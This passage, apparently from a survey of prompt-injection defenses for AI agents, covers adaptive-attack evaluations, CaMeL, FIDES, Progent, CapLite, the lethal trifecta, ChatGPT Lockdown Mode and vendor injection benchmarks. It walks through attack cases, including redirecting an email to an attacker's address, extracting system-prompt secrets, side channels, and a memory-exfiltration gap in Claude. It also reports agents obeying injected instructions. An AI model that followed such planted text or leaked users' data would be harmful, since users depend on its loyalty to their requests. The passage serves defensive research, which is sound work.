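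A fixed test can even rank two defenses in the wrong order, which could lead a developer to choose the weaker one. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared spotlighting with a simple reminder to behave safely, on 300 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With fixed prompts, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against spotlighting and 8.0% against the reminder. With adaptive attacks, spotlighting failed nearly twice as often as the reminder, 31.3% of the time compared with 16.3%. These were jailbreaks, which spotlighting wasn't designed to stop, so the rates don't carry over to hostile emails.

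Newer models still do much worse against attackers who adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 31% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 8% of tasks where the attacker wanted it to change something, such as a setting or an order, and 41% where the attacker only wanted to influence its answer. Unwanted changes are usually worse for the user.

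In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of its Gemini models and several open models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks collected from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. They therefore used a team of AI agents as the attacker and gave it harmless goals, such as getting an assistant that is booking a tutor to record some health data. Because these goals contain no danger to recognize, a model needs what Ye and colleagues call role perception to resist the attacks.

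Even the most robust models failed some of these tests, and every model's resistance fell as the attacking agents became more capable. The team had switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini, so the test measured only the models' training. Two team members, Saeed Mahloujifar and Kamalika Chaudhuri, had earlier helped develop SecAlign. If Kurakin and colleagues are right about the effect of attacker capability, a defense that passes an adaptive test this year may need retesting when better attacking models appear.

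Makers of new defenses have started to respond, though unevenly. *CounterSteer* (2026) treats a test by an attacker who knows the defense as the standard to meet. *RAISED* (2026) is more careful than most claims from 2024 and claims protection only against fixed attacks. It reports trying an adaptive attack program that, for most combinations, never found a first success to learn from, and it warns that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Defenses for web-browsing agents lag behind, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes their adaptive testing as still limited in scope.

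### A filter on what comes out

The studies above mostly measured whether a model would obey an injected instruction. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, looked at secrets, such as passwords that developers leave in a system prompt. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. The attacker was a user typing into a chatbot, so this was direct injection.

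One test used Gemini 2.5 Pro with three secrets in its system prompt and its safety filters off, and tried nine configurations. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and learned from the replies. In the first 25 rounds, most defenses leaked only fragments. With up to 500 rounds, every defense that depended on the model or on screening the user's input eventually failed. The input screen failed at round 39, written security rules at 49, delimiters at 84, and a ranking of instructions written into the prompt at 247. Prompt sandwiching lasted until round 277, so a 25-round test would have made it look very safe.

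Only the configurations with an output filter had no leaks. The filter is ordinary code that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks it if it contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the filter and the program that scored leaks both searched for exact pieces of the system prompt. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The paper acknowledges this problem. All the other defenses combined also did fairly well without the filter, leaking 23 times in 5,000 attacks. The low severity scores mean that none of those leaks included a complete secret.

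The filter's main advantage is that nothing an attacker tells the model can change the filter's rules. The filter works best when a developer can list exactly what must not get out, which is possible for a password but much harder for the contents of an inbox. For passwords, the paper recommends the simpler remedy of keeping the password in separate software that performs the sensitive operation, so that the model never receives it.

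## 2025–2026: CaMeL and other designs that enforce rules outside the model

In March 2025, ten researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It describes CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", a system that controls all of an agent's actions with fixed rules in ordinary code, like those of an output filter. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to let one model plan and use tools while another reads untrusted text, and it fixes a flaw in that proposal.

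### The wrong address for Bob

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) retells the example that exposed the flaw, which was new to him. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

Willison's 2023 design would handle the request like this:

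1. The privileged model, which sees only the user's words, plans the steps: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. The controller fetches the notes and stores them as `$VAR1`.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and writes out the name and the address, which the controller stores as `$VAR2` and `$VAR3`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the document named in `$VAR2` and email it to `$VAR3`.

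Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the notes that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The plan stays the same, and the assistant makes no unexpected tool call. But `$VAR3` contains the wrong address, so the controller sends the document to the attacker. The privileged model can't detect the switch because it never receives the address.

Programmers distinguish a program's control flow (which steps run, and in what order) from its data flow (the values that pass between steps). The 2023 design protected only the control flow. Willison's ban on outbound links and images would not have helped either, because the user had asked the assistant to send an email.

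### How CaMeL runs the same request

CaMeL keeps both models, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a concrete version of the dual-LLM pattern. The main difference is that the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before the assistant reads anything untrusted. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes("last meeting")
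title = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The program uses a restricted version of Python, which CaMeL's designers chose because language models already write Python well. They also built their own interpreter to run the program. It breaks the code into a tree of small operations and carries them out one at a time, so it can record which earlier values each new value came from.

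The interpreter keeps these records in tags called capabilities. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a capability lists a value's sources and the people who may read it. In Bob's case, `address` came from `notes`, so its tag shows that anyone who can edit the notes could have influenced it. The tag on `document` lists the people who may read it.

Before any tool runs, the interpreter calls a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for `send_email` might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source or belong to someone already allowed to read the attachment. The attacker's address fails both conditions, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. Bob's real address passes if he is on the document's list of readers. Otherwise the user has to approve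 the email even though it is legitimate.

The attacker could also tamper with `title` to make the assistant fetch a different file. Under this policy, Bob could then receive the wrong document, but only one he already had permission to read. An injection can't add a step to the program, and the policy limits what a corrupted value can do.

Willison also points out a privacy benefit. The company that runs the privileged model sees the user's request but not the notes or emails. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could read them.

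### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

With OpenAI's o3 as the model, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack caused the kinds of harm CaMeL aims to prevent. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures, add that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) tested CaMeL independently and found it significantly slower than defenses that change the prompt or filter the text.

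Those harms don't include false text, so a hostile email can still produce a misleading summary, as in Willison's 2023 design.

CaMeL also has side channels, which leak information without passing it directly to a tool. Suppose a program fetches an outside web page once for every name on a private list. The page's owner can count the visits and learn how long the list is, even though no name left the system. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system. One used a similar indirect dependence, and the other used errors that an attacker can trigger.

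Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admitted he still hadn't fully figured out Amazon's permissions system. Anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous". If the policies are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for approval and users start approving requests carelessly, as he had predicted in 2023. Willison cited the security researcher Troy Hunt, who had fallen for a phishing email the month before because he was jet-lagged.

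Even so, Willison considered CaMeL the first credible defense against prompt injection that didn't just add more AI. He acknowledged that he liked it partly because it built on his own work. He also liked it because a rule about who may receive a document applies even to attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a detector's score measures how often it caught past attacks.

### Microsoft's labels

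Two months later, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) presented Microsoft's FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Like CaMeL, FIDES tracks where data came from and checks a policy before each tool call. It gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which specifies who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label. Trusted and untrusted data together count as untrusted, which Costa and colleagues write as T ⊔ U = U. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both:

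{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

With these labels, once an ordinary agent read a stranger's email, its context would count as untrusted, and the software would have to block every consequential action from then on. FIDES therefore stores a tool result in a variable, outside the planning model's context, whenever the result would make the context's label more restrictive. Trusted results can still go into the context.

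The planning model in FIDES can also read a variable's contents, but its context then takes on the variable's label and the software restricts its later actions. CaMeL's planning model can't read an email and then write new steps, although the program it writes can loop over a list or take one of several branches.

FIDES turned Willison's exception for fixed lists of answers into a general rule. The software can force the quarantined model to answer in a set format, such as yes or no, and record that format in the label. A policy can then allow an action based on an untrusted yes or no but block one based on an untrusted sentence.

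Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the action's arguments come from trusted data. The other allows data to go only to people who may read it. A follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), lets a tool that sends data run if the call satisfies either policy. The email to Bob fails the first policy because his address comes from untrusted notes, but it passes the second if he may read the document. An email to the attacker's address fails both policies.

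FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. So hiding text from the planning model was not enough by itself, as in the Bob example. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

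FIDES doesn't prevent side channels either. It controls direct flows of data, but someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer something about private data. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would stop the agent from doing almost anything visible to outsiders once it had read a secret.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues thought researchers were judging these designs unfairly. Tests on AgentDojo had shown that CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems could reduce task completion by up to 30%, but the undefended agents in those comparisons acted without asking anyone for approval. Real products often ask for it. GitHub Copilot's chat in Microsoft's code editor, for example, reads files freely but requires approval for other tool calls. An agent that can show that an action follows the rules doesn't need to ask for approval.

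The researchers therefore counted how many approvals an agent needed across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, a basic agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average. The same agent with labels and policy checks needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. All three completed similar numbers of tasks.

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model knows the policies, tries to avoid breaking them, and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If the user wants the agent to do everything on an emailed to-do list, an agent that reads the list without endorsement needs approval for each of, say, ten actions. With Prudentia, the user can endorse the email once instead. Using o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%.

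Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but each endorsement matters more, because a user who endorses a hostile email gives every instruction in it the authority of the user's own words. The study can't show how often users would make this mistake, because it had no human participants and assumed that the reviewer would stop every attack. It also left out approvals in failed tasks, where the agents often kept retrying blocked actions, so real users would probably see more requests than these figures suggest.

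### Progent's rules for each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. Progent, which a group including Dawn Song of UC Berkeley published in April 2025, can work as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools. When a user makes a request, a language model writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules. The model can update the rules after each call as the agent gathers more information.

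Progent's designers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues consider it one of the easiest designs to add to an existing agent but note that it doesn't track where an argument came from.

In the example of Bob's document, Progent's rules can't name his address at the start because it is in the notes. The model that writes the rules could allow emails to any address, including the attacker's. Or it could update the rules after the agent has read the notes, but then the attacker's text can influence it. Progent's checks are as reliable as any other code, but a language model writes the rules they enforce.

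### Six patterns for narrower agents

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published general advice for developers. The fourteen authors came from IBM, Invariant Labs, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, and some had worked on CaMeL or FIDES. They thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they recommended agents with more limited abilities. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

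| Pattern | What the developer restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The agent can trigger tools but never reads their results | Sending the user to a web page |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent chooses its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Emailing today's schedule to the user's boss |
| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one document and return a limited answer | Picking out this month's invoices for the accounts department |
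| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only as variables | Showing the user a summary of a web page |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, and software tracks the data | CaMeL |
| Context minimization | The software removes text that the agent no longer needs | Quoting a car price after deleting the customer's original message |

In the plan-then-execute example, the user names the boss, so the agent can set the recipient's address before it opens the calendar. A hostile calendar entry could then change the text of the email but not where it goes. Bob's request doesn't have this protection.

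Developers can still get details wrong when they apply the patterns. For an agent that writes software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert untrusted documentation into a strict format, with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether a creative attacker could plant a harmful suggestion even within 30 characters.

### Where the rules came from

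Narisetty and colleagues trace most of these ideas to three pieces of work from the 1970s on computers that several people shared.

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, published in 1977, keeps unreliable information from corrupting important data. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level, and a program at a low level can't change anything at a higher one. FIDES applies nearly the same rule to its planning model, which can no longer take certain actions after it opens an untrusted variable.

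James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, software that must check every attempt to use something protected, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. CaMeL's interpreter and Progent's proxy try to do this job for tool calls. Anderson's conditions help locate their weaknesses. A side channel is a route the monitor doesn't check, and rules that a language model writes afresh for every request are hard to verify.

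Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, the source of least privilege, also recommended denying access unless a rule permits it and keeping the protective software simple. Progent follows least privilege closely by allowing only the tool calls the current task seems to need.

CaMeL also took the word "capability" from this tradition, but changed its meaning. In older systems, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. In CaMeL, a capability is a record attached to a value, and a separate policy determines what the agent may do with that value.

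Engineers have long relied on such rules in operating systems, which is a good reason to expect the approach to work. But those systems could usually tell which program was requesting access. An agent's software has to work out which of several documents influenced a value that a language model produced, and if it gets the source wrong, it enforces the wrong rule.

### Small models write poor rules

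CaMeL, Progent and similar designs need a language model to write programs or rules that software then enforces. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested whether small models can do this. They ran several designs on AgentDojo with 15 downloadable models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and had each model write its own programs or rules. They used one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

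| Defense | Tasks solved without attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attack success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL remained secure, with only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeding, 17 of them on a single model. But on eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program. IBM's Granite-4.2-8B did worst, failing in 68% of runs because it returned no code. CaMeL gives a model up to ten chances to repair its program, which helps explain its high token use.

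Progent, by contrast, let at least one attack through on 14 of the 15 models. Its rules also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that the agents tried to make under attack. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, attack success against Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest. The larger models were also easier to attack with no defense, and their rules didn't make up for that weakness.

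Even when small models wrote its rules, Progent stopped about 70% of the attacks that succeeded against undefended agents, so the figure of 14 out of 15 makes it sound worse than it was. Its protection depends on the model that writes the rules, so a developer can learn little from a result obtained with GPT-4o about an agent that runs on a phone.

Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, gives this job to ordinary code instead of the model. The code uses the tools' names and descriptions to sort them into those that read and those that change something. The planning model must commit to every change before the agent reads any data. The code then allows a change only if each argument that determines who or what the change affects, such as a recipient or an amount, appears in the user's request. Since Bob's address appears only in the notes, CapLite would stop and ask the user to confirm it.

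No attack in the main test succeeded against CapLite. Without the check on arguments, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the planning model could add changes after reading, 53 succeeded.

CapLite solved about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens, but it still solved far fewer than the undefended agents. Requests for confirmation caused only about a tenth of its failures, even though nobody answered them in the test. More often, it failed because the small model left a necessary change out of its plan. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, so an injection could still put false information in an email to the right person.

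### Plans that have to change

AgentDojo suits designs that plan in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark do. For example, an agent buying something might reach a checkout page with an instruction to log in first, and a program written before the agent saw that page may have no step for logging in.

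CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Progent completed between 3% and 25%, and undefended agents between 10% and 60%. Li and colleagues found that Progent had difficulty choosing the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful.

*DRIFT* (2025), an earlier paper, had reported the same weakness in CaMeL. Its system starts with a plan but lets a language model approve departures from it. On the six AgentDojo tasks that need replanning, CaMeL completed none and DRIFT completed 17.8%. Hao Li led both studies, so a competitor of CaMeL's designers chose the tasks on which CaMeL did worst, but the result still follows directly from how CaMeL works.

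The score of zero may still exaggerate the problem. CaMeL needs policies written for each new set of tools, and Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests because writing those policies would have taken too much work. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which rules out the usual way of handling an unexpected step.

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, looked much more practical on AgentDyn. It completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 9% of the time. But those attacks were fixed, and the model had already failed Nasr and colleagues' adaptive test. A developer who wants an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way has to choose between a design that can't do the task and a model that a persistent attacker can probably fool.

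### Attackers who know the rules

Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL out of their 2025 tests, so it remained unclear how such designs fare against adaptive attackers. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a small test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They tested eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated everything three times.

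On average, the fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defense and 4.2% of the time with Progent. The team then tried an adaptive attack aimed at the model that updates Progent's rules, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent's designers had found rates between about 0.5% and 4.2% in similar tests with GPT-4o.

The small drop from 4.2% to 2.6% doesn't show that adapting to Progent is useless, because the researchers used a single template and suspect that their changes also made the attack less effective against the agent itself. No attack succeeded in the office setting even without Progent, so the useful evidence comes from the bank and Slack settings. Progent also reduced the share of tasks solved under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to the language model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on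 this kind of design, but they were open about these weaknesses.

Ma and colleagues ran a broader test, giving their automated attacker 389 cases from the bank, Slack and travel settings and six rounds to improve each injection. They used five models, all more capable than the one Narisetty and colleagues used.

| Model | Tasks solved, no defense | Tasks solved, Progent | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Adaptive attacks, no defense | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, CaMeL |
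|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The first three columns of figures are for tasks without an attack. CaMeL lowered scores on these tasks by 25 to 51 percentage points, much more than the seven points its designers reported with o3. That may be because o3 is better at writing programs, though Ma and colleagues also left out the office setting. Progent lowered scores by at most 11 points, but GPT-4o wrote its rules, whichever model ran the agent.

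Adapting the attack barely helped against CaMeL, whose highest attack success rate was 1.8% with both the fixed and the adaptive attack. This would be expected from its design, because rewording an injection can fool a classifier that judges the wording, but it doesn't change the fact that an address came from a stranger's notes. DRIFT, which has a language model judge some actions while the agent runs, did worse, with attack success rates of up to 9.0%.

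These results support the approach, but they are weaker evidence than the tests that defeated detectors and trained models. Ma and colleagues' attacker had a small budget and didn't know which defense it faced. To save money, it also practiced against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper model, so a better-prepared attacker would probably do better against both. CaMeL's rates were low partly because, with GPT-4o mini, it finished only about a quarter of the users' tasks, and an agent that can't finish its program has fewer chances to do harm.

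The guarantees also depend on correct labels and policies. The benchmarks supply these, but a company would have to label its own email, files and customer records. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES trusts any data that someone forgot to label, so an attacker who finds such data doesn't need to defeat the policy check.

Narisetty and colleagues list the attacks a proper test should include: forging the source of data, persuading users to approve harmful actions, using side channels, and reaching the attacker's goal using only actions the rules already allow. They say they will study the last of these next.

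## 2026: What AI companies put into their products

CaMeL and FIDES need policies for every set of tools, and CaMeL leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using simpler defenses for widely used assistants. They limited what an assistant could access or send, trained models to resist injections, and added classifiers that check an agent's actions as well as the text it reads.

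### Removing the way out

In June 2025, Willison described the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Developers can check whether an assistant combines all three, and is therefore open to data theft, without testing its model. An email assistant usually does, since it can read the user's inbox, receive mail from strangers and forward messages. If the developer removes its ability to send anything, the assistant may still obey a stranger's hidden instruction, but it can't leak the user's mail.

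The trifecta concerns theft, so it doesn't cover an injection that makes an agent delete files. Meta included that danger in its Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of these things in one session:

- process untrusted input
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate with the outside world

If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

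Willison liked the rule but objected that two of these can be enough to cause harm. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things might damage a public website without access to private data. The rule also relies on human approval for the hardest cases, such as an email assistant.

OpenAI built Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, on the same principle. The company first described it in February 2026 and released it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the setting disables tools by fixed rules and that most users don't need it.

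With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT also can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and its deep research and agent modes are off. On personal accounts, the setting blocks live access to connected apps, and changes made in them, where either would conflict with its protections. In a managed workplace, administrators decide which apps remain available. Much of this resembles Willison's 2023 ban on outbound links and images.

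The model can still read an injection. Suppose a user uploads a contract with a hidden instruction to misstate the price and send the conversation to a web address. ChatGPT can't contact the address, but it may give the user the wrong price. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting because it removes one part of the trifecta. The setting protects people who can do without an agent but does little for those who want one. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which may work with a company's private code.

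A fixed rule can fail if it has a gap. Claude's chat assistant remembers facts about its users and can open web pages, so Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed or its own search tool had returned. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had found an exception in this rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception. Fixed rules have the advantage that an engineer can find a gap and close it. When a trained model fails, the developer can train it on that attack but can't be sure that the next version will resist a slightly different one.

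Microsoft had a harder problem in Word, where Håkon Måløy found that an injection in one document could spread to others through Copilot. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before the finding became public, but Willison wrote that no mitigation yet covered the whole class of attack. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a deployed form of FIDES, so Microsoft has put that research into use, but users of Copilot in Word were still exposed.

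### Models that resist more often

Training a model to resist prompt injection lets it keep all of its tools, which makes this approach more attractive to a company selling agents. But an attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on Anthropic's 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. Rival models did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

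Narisetty and colleagues attribute the same figures to coding tests, but the figures more likely come from the Gray Swan benchmark for tool use. Anthropic lists that benchmark separately from coding in the model's system card, the company's report on its tests of the model.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

- 1 − (1 − 0.047)<sup>10</sup> = 38% after ten attempts
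- 1 − (1 − 0.047)<sup>100</sup> = 99% after a hundred attempts

Persistence helps an attacker less than the single-attempt figure suggests. The measured success rate is slightly lower than that figure predicts at ten attempts and much lower at a hundred, most likely because the model is weak in some situations and strong in others. If a model always resisted in a third of the scenarios, no number of attempts could push the success rate above two-thirds. But 63% is still high, and testing a hundred attempts doesn't establish whether the model would withstand a thousand in the remaining cases.

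Anthropic later retired that benchmark because its models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it used a new one built with Gray Swan, the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and other developers. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and builds on a public contest organized by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026).

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest 15-attempt rate at 16.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so the 15-attempt rate would have been 38% if attempts were independent. The lower actual rate suggests that Sol's weaknesses, like those of Opus 4.5,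 were concentrated in certain scenarios.

These are big improvements, but the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic helped build it and ran the comparison. Anthropic also reports tests with attackers who learn from their failures. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models used extended reasoning.

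| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

In the first two rows, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them. The last row adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

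Success rates per attempt and per scenario can give very different impressions. In coding, fewer than one attempt in 170 succeeded against the unprotected Opus 5, yet an attacker with 200 attempts got through in about a third of the scenarios. In the graphical interface, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If a company's work resembled that scenario, about 7.5% of attempts against it would succeed.

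The attacker in the graphical tests practiced directly on the test cases. In the coding tests it practiced on earlier models, so the coding figures may understate what an attacker could do after practicing on Opus 5.

More capable models weren't always more resistant. In the browser tests without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% on the smaller Sonnet 5. A buyer therefore can't infer a model's resistance from its general ability and would need test results for the kind of work the agent will do.

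In tests from February 2026, the success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in coding tests. In a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Fernando Irarrázaval ran the same model as an email assistant and invited the public to make it reveal a secret. According to Willison, about 2,000 people took part and none succeeded in 6,000 attempts.

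Willison took this as a sign that training by the large companies was making injections much harder. He still wouldn't use such an assistant where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where the volunteers had failed. The graphical tests support his caution.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the September model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that at least in some circumstances it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5 as well.

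According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second score counts single attempts, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. That score can't be compared with Anthropic's figures because the attacks were different. Narisetty and colleagues note that OpenAI has said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

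### When more training attacks don't help

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) described an experiment in which collecting more successful attacks and training a model to resist them went wrong. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks.

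One tool, PISmith, succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks neither had seen. Against the most successful attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

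The researchers think repetition explains at least part of this. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse the trick with different wording, so a model can train on thousands of attacks and still learn to resist only a few kinds. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these compared the attacks' wording rather than their technique.

A difference of eight tasks could easily be chance, and the researchers had chosen tasks that were already easy to attack. The same pattern appeared in three of their four setups, which makes it more believable but doesn't show that it would hold for a large commercial model. Still, the number of attacks in a company's training set is a poor measure of how well its model will resist a new one.

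The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the resulting models. Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. When not under attack, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks after training, up from 61.86% before.

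### A classifier in place of the "OK" button

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it used to ask for permission often. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

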